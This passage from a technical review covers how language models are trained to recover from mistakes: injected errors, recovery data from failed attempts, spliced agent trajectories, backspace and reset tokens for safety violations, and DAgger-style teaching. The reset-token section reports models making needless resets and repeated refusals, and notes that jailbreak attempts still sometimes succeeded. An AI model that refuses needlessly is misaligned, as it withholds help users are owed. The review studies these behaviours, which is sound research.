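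At low rates, fake mistakes worked at least as well as genuine errors. Average accuracy was 94.1% at a 5% rate and 95.5% at 10%, compared with 93.3% and 94.9% for genuine errors. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%, while genuine errors gave 97.5%. The drop may come from fake mistakes that are actually valid steps, because each one teaches the model to abandon a step it should keep. Cundy and Ermon's SequenceMatch takes this approach further by inserting random tokens, each followed by a backspace.

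A second shortcut inserted any quantity from the problem statement that the solution had not yet mentioned. It was slightly harder to prepare and performed worse, with a peak average of 93.5%.

### Errors that the injector did not write

Wu and colleagues got much less benefit from the same idea. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2) on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. For each task, they trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors, with the wrong steps masked.

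To make the multiplication errors realistic, they inspected the errors that clean-trained models made and wrote an injector with six types of error, such as a wrong carry or a wrong digit. To test the injector, they collected 100 solutions with real errors from each clean-trained model and sampled 10,000 injected errors at the point where each solution went wrong. The injector reproduced the exact wrong step at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3. They did not run this test for Sudoku.

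Training on errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. It raised Sudoku accuracy by about 10 points each for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, but not at all for gemma-3. The Sudoku gains make "fails" a strong word, but the tests of recovery itself support it better.

In those tests, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off just after its first error, had the error-trained model continue, and checked whether the next step flagged the mistake and whether the step after that was right. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected errors on Sudoku, and gemma-3 recognised 83% on multiplication. For errors made by the clean-trained versions, these rates fell to 8% and 20%. Qwen2.5's recognition rate on multiplication fell less, from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%.

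The paper calls the second kind of errors "on-policy", but they came from the clean-trained version of each model rather than the model being tested. The two versions share a base model and a task and probably fail in similar places, but the tested model's own errors could be easier or harder to recover from. The paper does not measure recovery from those errors. It also suggests that on-policy reinforcement learning works because it avoids this mismatch, but does not test this with a reinforcement-learning run.

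When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong step 25% of the time. It recognised but failed to correct 38% of the errors, and repeated the wrong step in only about 15%. Its results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's discussion section that a model which recognises an error without correcting it almost always repeats it. Neither more random sampling nor extra weight on the correction in the loss closed the gap between recognising errors and correcting them.

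### Why the results differ

The two papers disagree less about accuracy than their conclusions suggest. Each multiplication solution in Wu and colleagues' data has seven calculations and, averaged over the whole mixture, half an injected error, or about 7% per step. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, error rates of 5% and 10% raised average accuracy by only 1.5 and 3.1 points, and large gains required rates of 20% or more. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a small gain at a 7% rate is unsurprising.

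The amount of training also differs. Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 updates on batches of four sequences of up to 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 41 million tokens. When Ye and colleagues started from an already pretrained model, they succeeded only by updating every weight and training on as many tokens again as pretraining had used. A longer run might therefore have helped the smaller models, but too little training would not obviously explain why recognition was excellent for one source of errors and poor for the other.

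The kind of error probably matters more. In the school problems, the solver names the wrong quantity, then picks a different one before calculating anything. In the multiplication problems, the error is a finished sum, so the solver must redo the same calculation and get a different result while the wrong result is still in the text to copy.

Wu and colleagues considered whether the difficulty of checking was the obstacle, since checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it. They added Sudoku because checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one. Error recognition still collapsed on Sudoku. But half of the injected errors were moves that the solver could not yet have deduced, and detecting those takes more than looking for a repeated number.

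Differences in context best explain why near-complete coverage of the errors did not help. Suppose a model gets 95% of additions right and checks each sum by silently redoing it. An injector that alters sums at random mostly alters ones the model can do, so the model detects 95% of the alterations. It detects none of its own errors, even if the wrong numbers are identical to the inserted ones, because it makes the same mistake when it redoes the sum.

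Real models are less extreme than the one in this example, as the 78% for Qwen2.5 shows. But the example explains how a model can recognise nearly every injected error and still miss real ones. The probe's drop from 99% to about 60% in Ye and colleagues' work fits this explanation. In training, the model would be unable to do only 5% of the altered sums, and those are the examples it most needs to learn from.

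All of this evidence concerns distribution shift. The prompts contain everything a solver needs, so there is no latent variable and a model could in principle check every step. Ortega and colleagues' fast-food assistant can't check its claims without the menu. Suppose that in one out of five training transcripts, the assistant names a dish that isn't on the menu and then withdraws the claim. A model that never sees the menu would learn to withdraw about a fifth of its claims, whether or not they were correct.

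Error injection addresses part of the self-delusion problem. A program chooses the inserted step, so the step is an intervention, and the text after it shows what a knowledgeable writer would do next. This resembles the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues propose, except that a program produces the wrong actions instead of the model.

### Recovery data from a model's own failures

Making synthetic errors more realistic is difficult. Wu and colleagues asked language models to write the errors, but the models often acknowledged the errors as they made them or produced implausible ones. The alternative is to collect the errors the model makes when solving problems, which requires a way to check answers and a source of good continuations.

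Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, take both from the model's own attempts at problems with known answers. Their starting models are 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that had already trained on the output of the reasoning model R1. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts each of 3,000 hard maths problems eight times.
2. A program keeps the attempts with wrong answers and cuts each one off halfway.
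3. The model writes five new continuations from each half-finished attempt.
4. The program keeps the continuations that reach the right answer.

The model then trains on the results, with the loss covering only the new continuation. If x is the problem, y the first half of the failed attempt and z₁, …, z_m the tokens of the continuation, the loss is

−Σⱼ log P(zⱼ | x, y, z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁)

The mask has the same purpose as in error injection. The model reads its old mistakes without learning to write them.

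For comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the attempts that had succeeded outright, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Both methods used 6,000 solutions. AIME and Minerva test maths, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA tests science. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | 7B, before | 7B, correct attempts | 7B, recovery data | 14B, before | 14B, correct attempts | 14B, recovery data |
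|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| GPQA | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 57.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Minerva | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 47.4 | 50.7 |

Training on recovery data gave modestly better results than training on correct attempts on every test. The abstract highlights a rise from 37.6% to 47.8% on Minerva, but training on correct attempts alone accounts for nine of those ten points. Across all seven tests, the advantage of recovery data averages about 1.4 points for each model.

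Part of that advantage may be unrelated to recovery. Nobody checked that the first half of each failed attempt contained an error, and some attempts must have gone wrong only later, so those examples pair a correct beginning with a correct ending. The recovery data also come only from problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, while many of the correct attempts are at easier problems. A fairer comparison would match the difficulty of the problems and separately examine beginnings known to contain an error.

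Chen and colleagues claim that training on correct attempts stops helping as the data grow, while recovery data continue to help. On AIME 2025, the 7B model's accuracy with correct attempts fell from 35.3% at 8,000 examples to 30.0% at 10,000. With recovery data, it reached 43.3% at 10,000. But that run included a second round of data, made by repeating the procedure on continuations that had failed in the first. With first-round data alone, accuracy fell from 40.0% at 8,000 examples to 33.3% at 10,000, a drop at least as large as with correct attempts. The benefit at 10,000 examples came from the second round, which had no equivalent for correct attempts.

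A model trained on a mixture of 4,000 correct attempts and 6,000 recovery examples scored slightly higher on four of five tests than one trained on 10,000 recovery examples. For example, it scored 62.0% instead of 60.0% on AIME 2024. On the fifth test, GPQA, it scored half a point lower.

The models' language changed too. After training on 8,000 recovery examples, the 7B model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times on AIME 2024, compared with 60 and 29 times after training on correct attempts. Such phrases show that the model revises more often, but not whether the revisions were needed or right.

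The selection step also limits what this method can teach. An error enters the training data only if the model recovers from it in at least one of five tries. If the model recovers 20% of the time from a given point, the chance of getting at least one example from that point is 67%. If it recovers 1% of the time, the chance is about 5%. The method therefore strengthens repairs the model can already make but offers little help with errors it almost never repairs. A second round gives the model another chance to recover from some of those errors.

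Nor are the data on-policy for long, since Chen and colleagues collect the failures before training and then go through them five times.

### Revision trajectories for agents

An agent's mistakes have consequences outside the text, and it may learn only at the end of a task that something went wrong. In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) build recovery data for this setting. They use "trajectory" to mean a record of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. They want the agent to change course soon after an error, before the rest of the trajectory depends on the error.

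They first need a failed trajectory and a successful one that begin in the same way. Monte Carlo tree search supplies them. The search grows a tree of possible actions by repeatedly choosing a promising point, adding a new action, playing the task out to the end, and passing the resulting reward back up the tree. To choose a point s, it uses the score

Q(s) + c √(log N_p(s) / N(s))

where Q(s) is the average reward from s so far, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N_p(s) is the number of visits to the point before it, and c is a constant. The second term favours points that the search has seldom tried. As *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, points out, the search serves only to collect training data, and the finished agent works without it.

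The agent's own model then identifies the first step in the failed trajectory that it can recognise as wrong. A program cuts the trajectory there, adds a short message in which the agent reflects on the error, and attaches the successful branch. The loss covers the message and the successful branch. A threshold on the final reward separates failures from successes, and a second threshold, which rises over training, excludes the weaker successes.

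Letting the model find the error matches the training data to its current ability. Cutting a trajectory at an error the model can't recognise would teach it to apologise for no visible reason. After training, the improved model can build new trajectories, and Yuan and colleagues expect it to recognise errors earlier in them. They report an average gain of 5.59% over other methods in three interactive environments, fewer repeated loops, and better results than training on expert trajectories.

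Splicing in a successful branch after a wrong action can make the trajectory inconsistent, a problem that doesn't arise in written maths. The branch began before the wrong action, so its observations don't reflect that action's effects. Suppose an agent should have opened a drawer in the hall but walked into the kitchen instead. In the spliced trajectory, it reflects on the mistake and then opens the drawer in the hall without walking back. The splice would be even more misleading if the agent had spent money or deleted a file.

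An agent trained on examples that leave out a mistake's effects may come to expect that admitting a mistake also undoes it. Cutting sooner after the mistake leaves out fewer of its effects. Letting the agent continue from the real state after its mistake, as Chen and colleagues do with text, would remove the problem, but it would require a continuation that succeeds from that state.

Other work trains agents on particular kinds of failure. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes PALADIN, a system that learns from large collections of failed tool calls how to diagnose a failure and retry with a corrected call. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) compares successes and failures on the same task under the same injected noise, and turns the differences into written advice on when and how to reflect. The advice guides the agent during training, but the stored examples omit it, so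 the trained agent has to work without it.

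## Tokens that delete or abandon what the model has written

A model that has learned to write "I made a mistake" still leaves the mistake in its output, where the reader has to skip over it. Several researchers have instead given models a backtracking action, an extra token the model can output to delete, reset or abandon text it has already written. A separate program then deletes the text.

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon) adds a backspace token that removes the previous token. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) combines a backspace with a cursor that the model can move into earlier text. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses a reset token that discards the whole answer so far. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to remove a single faulty passage by repeating it and then writing a replacement. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*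 (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) has the model output the number of tokens to remove instead of repeating the passage.

| Design | What the action removes | How often | Does the removed text stay in the model's context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SequenceMatch | The last token | Any number of times | No |
| Reviser | The token to the left of the cursor | Any number of times | Yes |
| Reset token | The whole answer so far | Once | Yes |
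| BSAFE | A passage of any length | Any number of times | Yes, in two copies |
| RLBF | The last X tokens | No stated limit | Yes |

### What the next attempt can see

A transformer generating text caches intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. When a SequenceMatch model outputs a backspace, the program drops the last token's entry from this cache and moves the position counter back by one. This takes almost no computation and restores the context the model had before the mistake.

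The model therefore has no record of having tried the wrong token, and gives it the same probability as before. Suppose it writes a wrong token with probability p, deletes a wrong token with probability d, and never deletes a right one. The chance that the token it finally keeps is wrong is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a model writes a wrong token 10% of the time and deletes 90% of its wrong tokens, deletion cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1%. If it writes a wrong token 90% of the time and still deletes 90% of them, the error rate only falls to 47%, and the model needs more than five attempts on average. If the program always picks the most probable action, the model can write and delete the same wrong token forever. Backspace with rollback therefore works well against unlucky samples but poorly against errors the model is confident about.

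The other designs hide the rejected text from the user but leave it in the model's context. The model can then avoid repeating it, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the abandoned answer helps the model write a safer one. But the model can also copy the rejected text, as Wu and colleagues' multiplication model did when it repeated its wrong sums. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of keeping the text in context, so they don't show whether it helps more than it hurts.

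### Penalising text that leaves the data

Maximum likelihood training doesn't teach a model to use a backspace token, because human text contains no backspaces. Cundy and Ermon therefore change the training objective so that it measures how often the model's text is unlike the data during generation.

They measure this with an occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency of each pair of a text s and a next action a:

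ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here p(a | s) is the policy, sₜ is the text after t actions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The sum over time matters because a text can occur more than once. If a model writes "the", "cat", a backspace, and then "dog", the text "the" occurs after the first action and again after the third. With γ at 0.9, its occupancy is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.729), or about 0.16.

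Training then tries to make the model's occupancy measure match that of the data. The chi-squared mixture divergence measures the mismatch by comparing the data with an equal mixture of the data and the model's output. For each pair it works out to

½ (ρ_data − ρ_model)² / (ρ_data + ρ_model)

summed over all pairs. If a pair never occurs in the data, its term is half the model's occupancy of it, so every visit adds to the loss.

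Suppose the data consist of two equally common texts, and the model writes each 45% of the time and nonsense the other 10%. The nonsense accounts for 95% of the mixture divergence, but it affects the maximum-likelihood loss only by taking probability away from the two real texts.

Text that stays outside the data also keeps adding to the mixture divergence. If a model makes an error and never returns to the data, every later pair lies outside it. Deleting the error at once limits this to two pairs, the wrong token and the backspace. With γ at 0.99, these two pairs have about 2% of the weight of a run that never returns.

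Nobody knows the true probability of a text under the data, so the divergence can't be calculated directly. The usual solution is to train a second network, a critic, to tell the model's texts from real ones, but training two networks against each other is often unstable. SequenceMatch uses the model's own outputs as the critic. If ℓ(a | s) is the score the network gives to action a, and s′ is the text after that action, the implied reward is

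r(s, a) = ℓ(a | s) − γV(s′), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp ℓ(a | s)

Training raises this reward on texts from the data, and a squared penalty limits its size on both those texts and texts the model has written.

The method therefore needs samples from the model, which are slow to produce. Cundy and Ermon store 1,000 of them in a replay buffer, use each one about eight times, and replace the oldest with new ones, so the samples are slightly off-policy. Even with this reuse, a training step took about five times as long as with maximum likelihood in the text experiment, and less than twice as long on arithmetic, where outputs are short.

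Training on backspaces also requires changing the input. A transformer normally processes a whole training text in one pass, but the actions "a, b, backspace" don't form a text. The program replaces the backspace with a second copy of "a" and hides the earlier "a" and the "b" from every later position, so each prediction depends only on text that hasn't been deleted.

### What the backspace added

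The model still needs demonstrations of the backspace. To provide them, the program inserts a noise token followed by a backspace at a small share of positions in the human text. The training target where the noise appears is still the correct token, so the model doesn't learn to write noise. Cundy and Ermon acknowledge that training conditions therefore differ slightly from those in use, but this worked better than giving no demonstrations.

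They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on web text using low-rank adapters. The model then continued 256-token openings for another 256 tokens. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human text, with 1 as the best score.

| Training | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| Maximum likelihood with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
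| Maximum likelihood with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

Adding backspaces to ordinary training made no difference, so the gain depends on the new objective. The comparison doesn't include the new objective without the backspace, so it can't show how much the backspace adds to it. The lead over the repetition penalty is also no larger than the stated uncertainty, which comes from two sets of 1,000 outputs.

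The second test used 5,000 training questions and 200 test questions on addition and subtraction in different number bases, such as −1240 − −4156 in base 7. Cundy and Ermon compared the effect of adding random tokens from the whole vocabulary to the solutions with that of adding digits valid in the question's base, which look much more like real errors.

Digit noise improved both SequenceMatch and a model trained by plain imitation on the same demonstrations, while random tokens helped only SequenceMatch. Cundy and Ermon suggest that the model learns from random noise what the backspace does, then learns from its own samples when to use it. Plain imitation doesn't train on the model's own samples, so it benefits only from noise that resembles the model's errors. Without noise, SequenceMatch gained little because it had never seen a backspace.

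Given four solutions that began with deliberately wrong digits, the best model used the backspace to delete them every time. The paper reports three correct final answers, but at least two of the printed answers are wrong. For 4354 + 33 in base 8, for instance, the model deleted the wrong digits but then wrote 4417 instead of 4407. On multiplication, accuracy rose only from 49% to between 53% and 56%.

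In another demonstration, Cundy and Ermon ended news articles with a random word, which the model usually deleted. But when "operations" followed the words "A recount is not automatic", the model continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said", making the stray word part of the speaker's job title. The backspace works on text that looks out of place, so the model may not delete a false statement that fits its context.

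The models in Diab's experiments have the same weakness. In training, each token had a 5% chance of being preceded by a wrong token and its immediate deletion. The wrong token came from within four positions in the same text. After training, the models deleted a needlessly repeated token with probability 0.85 to 0.87 and a correct one with probability 0.01 to 0.04, but they rarely caught a plausible token substituted for the correct one. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with inserted errors.

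Deletion had little effect on the overall quality of Diab's texts. Two versions of the 100-million-parameter model had the same extra training apart from the deletions, and three language-model judges gave them ratings that differed by less than their margins of error. A short round of reinforcement learning then rewarded text that didn't repeat itself and to which a larger model assigned a high probability. Deletions fell slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 per 100 tokens of output.

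### Starting the whole answer again

Later work on deletion has concentrated on safety violations, meaning text that breaks a developer's rules on harmful content. Deletion is most useful when an error is easier to recognise once written than to avoid. Zhang and colleagues note that safety violations are often easy to recognise once written, while false claims and faulty reasoning may be harder to spot.

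The reset token is simpler to train than a backspace. The model resets at most once and keeps the abandoned text in its context, so its output remains an ordinary sequence of tokens and standard training methods work without changes. The program that returns the answer discards everything up to the reset.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The data contain a prompt x, a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, checks openings of the unsafe answer, cut at random points, until it finds one that is already unsafe. The model then trains on the loss

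−log P(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x)

The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then give the safe answer, and the second teaches it to give the safe answer from the start. Neither term makes the unsafe opening more likely. Error injection masks its wrong steps for the same reason, so that the model doesn't learn to produce them.

The second step is direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In one kind of pair, the preferred response has an unsafe opening, a reset, and then a safe answer, while the rejected one is the complete unsafe answer. Both begin with the same words, so only the decision to reset and what follows it affect training. In the other kind, the preferred response is safe, and the rejected one starts safely, resets, and then turns unsafe.

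Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general ones, and tested them on 1,033 harmful prompts. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness in conversation.

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, same two steps without resets | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Violations, resets with the supervised step only | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Violations, resets with both steps | 6.1% | 1.5% |
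| Prompts with a reset, supervised step only | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Prompts with a reset, both steps | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench score without resets | 5.20 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench score with resets, both steps | 4.96 | 7.12 |

The models barely learned to reset by imitating demonstrations. They learned to do so in the preference step, and safety violations fell by 44% in Gemma and 71% in Llama. The paper's abstract gives a larger fall for Llama, from 6.1% to 1.5%, but 6.1% doesn't match either of the paper's baselines for that model. Llama Guard 2 was used both to select the training examples and to score the results, so the models may partly have learned that classifier's standards.

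Resets helped more when the models made more errors. Sampling answers at random, instead of always taking the most probable token, raised Llama's violation rate from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. Resets also made deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers less successful, though some still succeeded more than half the time against the smaller model.

Many of the resets were unnecessary. In one of the paper's examples, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again. The training pairs help explain this, because none penalises a needless reset that ends in another safe answer. Zhang and colleagues mention adding pairs that do as an option, but they did not try it.

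The paper doesn't give a rate of false resets, but another of its experiments allows a rough estimate. When the researchers lowered the reset token's score enough to almost completely suppress it, Llama's violation rate doubled to about 3%. On these figures, the model reset on half of all prompts, and this prevented violations on about 1.5% of all prompts. The rest of the improvement, from 5.2% to about 3%, came from training and didn't require the model to reset. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

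### Removing one passage

A reset wastes a lot of text when the error comes late. Sel and colleagues give the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then one offensive comment. With BSAFE, the model can correct the comment and keep the code.

After a faulty passage, a BSAFE model writes a backtrack token, repeats the passage exactly, then writes a replace token and a new version. The program uses the repetition to find the text to cut. Each kind of violation has its own pair of tokens, so a developer can make one kind of correction more or less frequent without affecting the others. A service for medical researchers, for example, could switch off the correction of medical advice.

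The loss excludes the original faulty passage but includes its repetition, so the model is trained to write harmful text, but only after a backtrack token.

A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote the 128,000 training examples, including the harmful passages and their replacements. In the test, the tested model had to continue 100 answers that began well and broke off just after turning toxic. With Gemma 2 9B, the result was harmful in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training, 45% with a reset method, and 9% with BSAFE. The test favored BSAFE over the reset method because the test answers had the same structure as BSAFE's training data.

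BSAFE barely changed scores on two maths tests, but it lowered the quality of answers to general questions. In the later RLBF paper, a language-model judge preferred an ordinary model's answers to these questions over a BSAFE-trained model's 71.8% of the time. Sel and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic answers in the training data, which they found generic.

The replacement, BSAFE+, starts from good answers written by the model to be trained. A program inserts a violation at a point where it fits the context. The correct continuation is then the rest of the original answer, in the model's own style. The judge's choices were now split almost evenly (49.4% against 50.6%).

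RLBF also shortens the correction. The model outputs one token for the kind of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, then continues writing. This took about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE. But the model has to count the tokens correctly, because too small a number leaves part of the violation in the answer and too large a number removes good text.

### Rewarding repairs of the model's own violations

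Inserted violations are still not the model's own. RLBF therefore adds a reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model writes complete answers and a second language model, the critic, looks for violations in them. If the answer contains a deletion, the critic checks whether the deleted passage was really a violation and whether the remaining answer is safe, coherent and useful. The reward depends on the result:

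| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted a passage that was fine | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in the answer | −1 |

These numbers determine how probable a violation must be before deletion has the higher expected reward. Suppose a passage is a violation with probability q, the rest of the answer is clean, and the model always continues well after a necessary deletion. Deleting the passage then earns an average reward of 1.5q − 0.5, and leaving it earns 1 − 2q, so deletion is better when q is above about 43%. If the model always continued badly, the threshold would be 65%. The reset token's preference pairs don't specify a comparable penalty for a needless reset.

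The training algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A small additional term keeps training the model on the supervised examples. Sel and colleagues ran two tests on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one, the answer already contained a violation partway through. In the other, the model received a harmful request and wrote the whole answer itself. The table gives the range of failure rates across the models.

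| Training | Violation already in the answer | Model writes the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Supervised training on deletion (BSAFE+) | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised training was enough for violations that someone else had inserted into the answer, as in its training data. It helped much less when the model had produced the violations itself. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers closed that gap. These results agree with Wu and colleagues' findings on arithmetic and Sudoku, and they include the reinforcement-learning run that study lacked, though on a different kind of error. RLBF also had more training than BSAFE+, but the second row suggests that reinforcement learning without deletion would not have achieved the same gain.

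Most of the improvement came from repairing violations instead of avoiding them. When Sel and colleagues prevented a trained RLBF model from using its deletion tokens, its failure rate on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% of the instruction-trained model. A developer who switches deletion off therefore loses most of the protection. The result fits the reward scheme, in which a clean answer and a repaired one both earn +1, so the model gains no extra reward by avoiding a violation that it can reliably delete.

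The method still worked with a less accurate critic. Replacing a critic that was right about 98% of the time on 100 test cases with one that was right 82% of the time raised the failure rate from 1–2% to 2–4%. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within half a point of the original models' scores.

### What deletion costs

Writing tokens that are later deleted takes time without helping the user. On harmful prompts, where resets are frequent, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model took about a second longer to show its first useful token and produced 12% less useful text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown while keeping safety similar. Diab's models needed between 1.2 and 1.5 actions for every token they kept, but most of the extra actions were cursor moves.

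Needless deletions can outnumber useful ones even when the model rarely deletes a correct token, because most tokens are correct. If 1% of tokens are wrong and a model deletes at the rates Diab measured for repeated and correct tokens, only 18% to 46% of its deletions remove an error. A needless backspace does little harm, since the model will probably write the same token again, but a needless reset can discard a long answer.

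Deletion is also harder when users read the text as the model writes it. RLBF holds back a small buffer of recent tokens and cuts deleted passages from it before they reach the screen. If the buffer holds 50 tokens and the model deletes a passage that began 80 tokens earlier, the user has already seen the first 30. A longer buffer hides more deleted text but delays the whole output. A reset can come at any point, so the program has to either hold back the whole answer or let text disappear while the user is reading it.

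A buffer doesn't help once an agent's output has had an effect elsewhere. If a model sends an email and then deletes the command from its context, the recipient still has the email, but the model has no record of it and may send it again. An agent should therefore keep the record of an action in its context even when the action was a mistake, and it has to repair the mistake with a new action, such as sending a correction.

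## Teacher answers on the model's own histories

An agent that has sent the wrong email can't learn what to do next from recordings of people who sent the right one, but it can learn from a teacher. The model acts, the teacher says what action the teacher would have taken in the same situation, and the model trains on that answer. The model's own action stays in the history, so the teacher's next answer is for a situation the model created.

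### DAgger

DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, runs this loop in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches.
3. A program adds these states and answers to all the earlier ones.
4. A new learner trains on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

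In one test, the learner steered a kart around a track floating in space. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly identical and gave no examples of recovery. When trained with DAgger, using one lap per round, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never had to get unstuck.

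A handwriting test comes closest to text generation. A classifier read words letter by letter and could use each guess to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained on its own guesses with DAgger.

### A teacher who knows the latent variable

DAgger is meant to prepare a learner for unfamiliar situations. Counterfactual teaching, which Ortega and colleagues propose to counter self-delusion, uses nearly the same loop, but because the teacher knows the latent variable θ. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every action the teacher might take, then samples its own action from those probabilities. The teacher reveals the action it would have taken, and the loss is −log of the probability the model gave that action. A program then discards the teacher's action and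 continues from the model's.

In the five-armed bandit, for example, suppose the model first pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. In 1,000 such games, arm 3 is the best arm in about 77, and the expert names it as the next pull in about 138. The model therefore learns to pull arm 3 again with probability 14%, down from 20% at the start. A model trained on recordings would raise that probability to 27%.

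The model chooses without seeing θ, so among training games with the same history, only the outcomes affect how often each value of θ occurs. Minimising the loss fits the average of the expert's answers over those games. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model converges to

P(next action | do(past actions), observations)

Every past action in the model's training histories is its own, so the model doesn't need a special mark to distinguish its actions from the expert's. DAgger's first round is an exception because it contains the expert's runs, in which past actions are evidence about θ. The influence of these runs shrinks as later rounds add data.

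Ortega and colleagues point out that a learner that can already predict the expert exactly gains less from DAgger, but still needs counterfactual teaching if the expert acts on a latent variable.

### Scheduled sampling

The expert has to answer during training because recorded answers no longer fit the history once the model chooses a different action. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues tried to train without new expert answers. Their method replaces some tokens of a training text with tokens sampled from the model, and more of them as training goes on. The target at each position is still the next token of the original text. They used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition.

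Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this objective has the wrong optimum. Suppose the training data consist of "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers. When the program replaces "Los" with the model's "New", the target is still "Angeles". If every first word comes from the model, each second word follows "New" half the time, and the model does best by ignoring the first word. If half the first words come from the model, the best model writes "New Angeles" in a quarter of the texts that begin with "New", and more training data would only bring a model closer to that figure.

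Huszár concedes that a model which ignores earlier words may recover from mistakes more easily. He speculates that the captioning system did well because its developers stopped training before it reached the optimum.

Scheduled sampling doesn't remove self-delusion either. Every recording of the prize-or-frog expert ends with a prize. If the program replaces the expert's choice with the other box, the target is still a prize, so the model still learns that its own choices always lead to a prize.

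### When the history can reveal the latent variable

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ask when a learner that can't see the latent variable can eventually match an expert who sees it. They assume that the variable stays fixed throughout each run, that a long enough history reveals it, and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. They also show that, with a logarithmic loss, counterfactual teaching is equivalent to an older algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that trains a separate policy for each step.

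Their main result bounds the learner's average shortfall per step over a very long run. For a learner trained like DAgger, the shortfall is at most Hε, where ε measures how far the learner still departs from the expert late in the run. H, like u in DAgger's bound, is the largest shortfall that one mistake can cause if the expert then takes over. For plain imitation, the bound adds up errors from the whole run, including the early ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that some problems come close to this bound, so a wrong first guess can keep lowering the learner's performance indefinitely.

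The on-policy guarantee also covers some learners that have no teacher. These learners infer possible rewards from the recordings and practise in the environment, trying to match the rewards the expert would earn.

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on a five-armed bandit in which each pull returns a "right" or "wrong" signal that is sometimes false. They compared the two ways of updating over 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials for each setting. The on-policy version matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. Plain imitation matched the expert in some settings but repeated a random arm in others, and a small change in either of the signal's error rates could make it fail.

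The boundary is sharp because each "wrong" has to outweigh the evidence for an arm that the model infers from having pulled it. If the expert picks the right arm 90% of the time, that evidence is 36 to 1 in the arm's favor. If the signal is false 2% of the time, "wrong" counts 49 to 1 against the arm, which is just enough. If the signal is false 5% of the time, "wrong" counts only 19 to 1 against it, and the model becomes more certain of a bad arm with each pull. A less accurate expert makes plain imitation safer because the expert's choices are weaker evidence.

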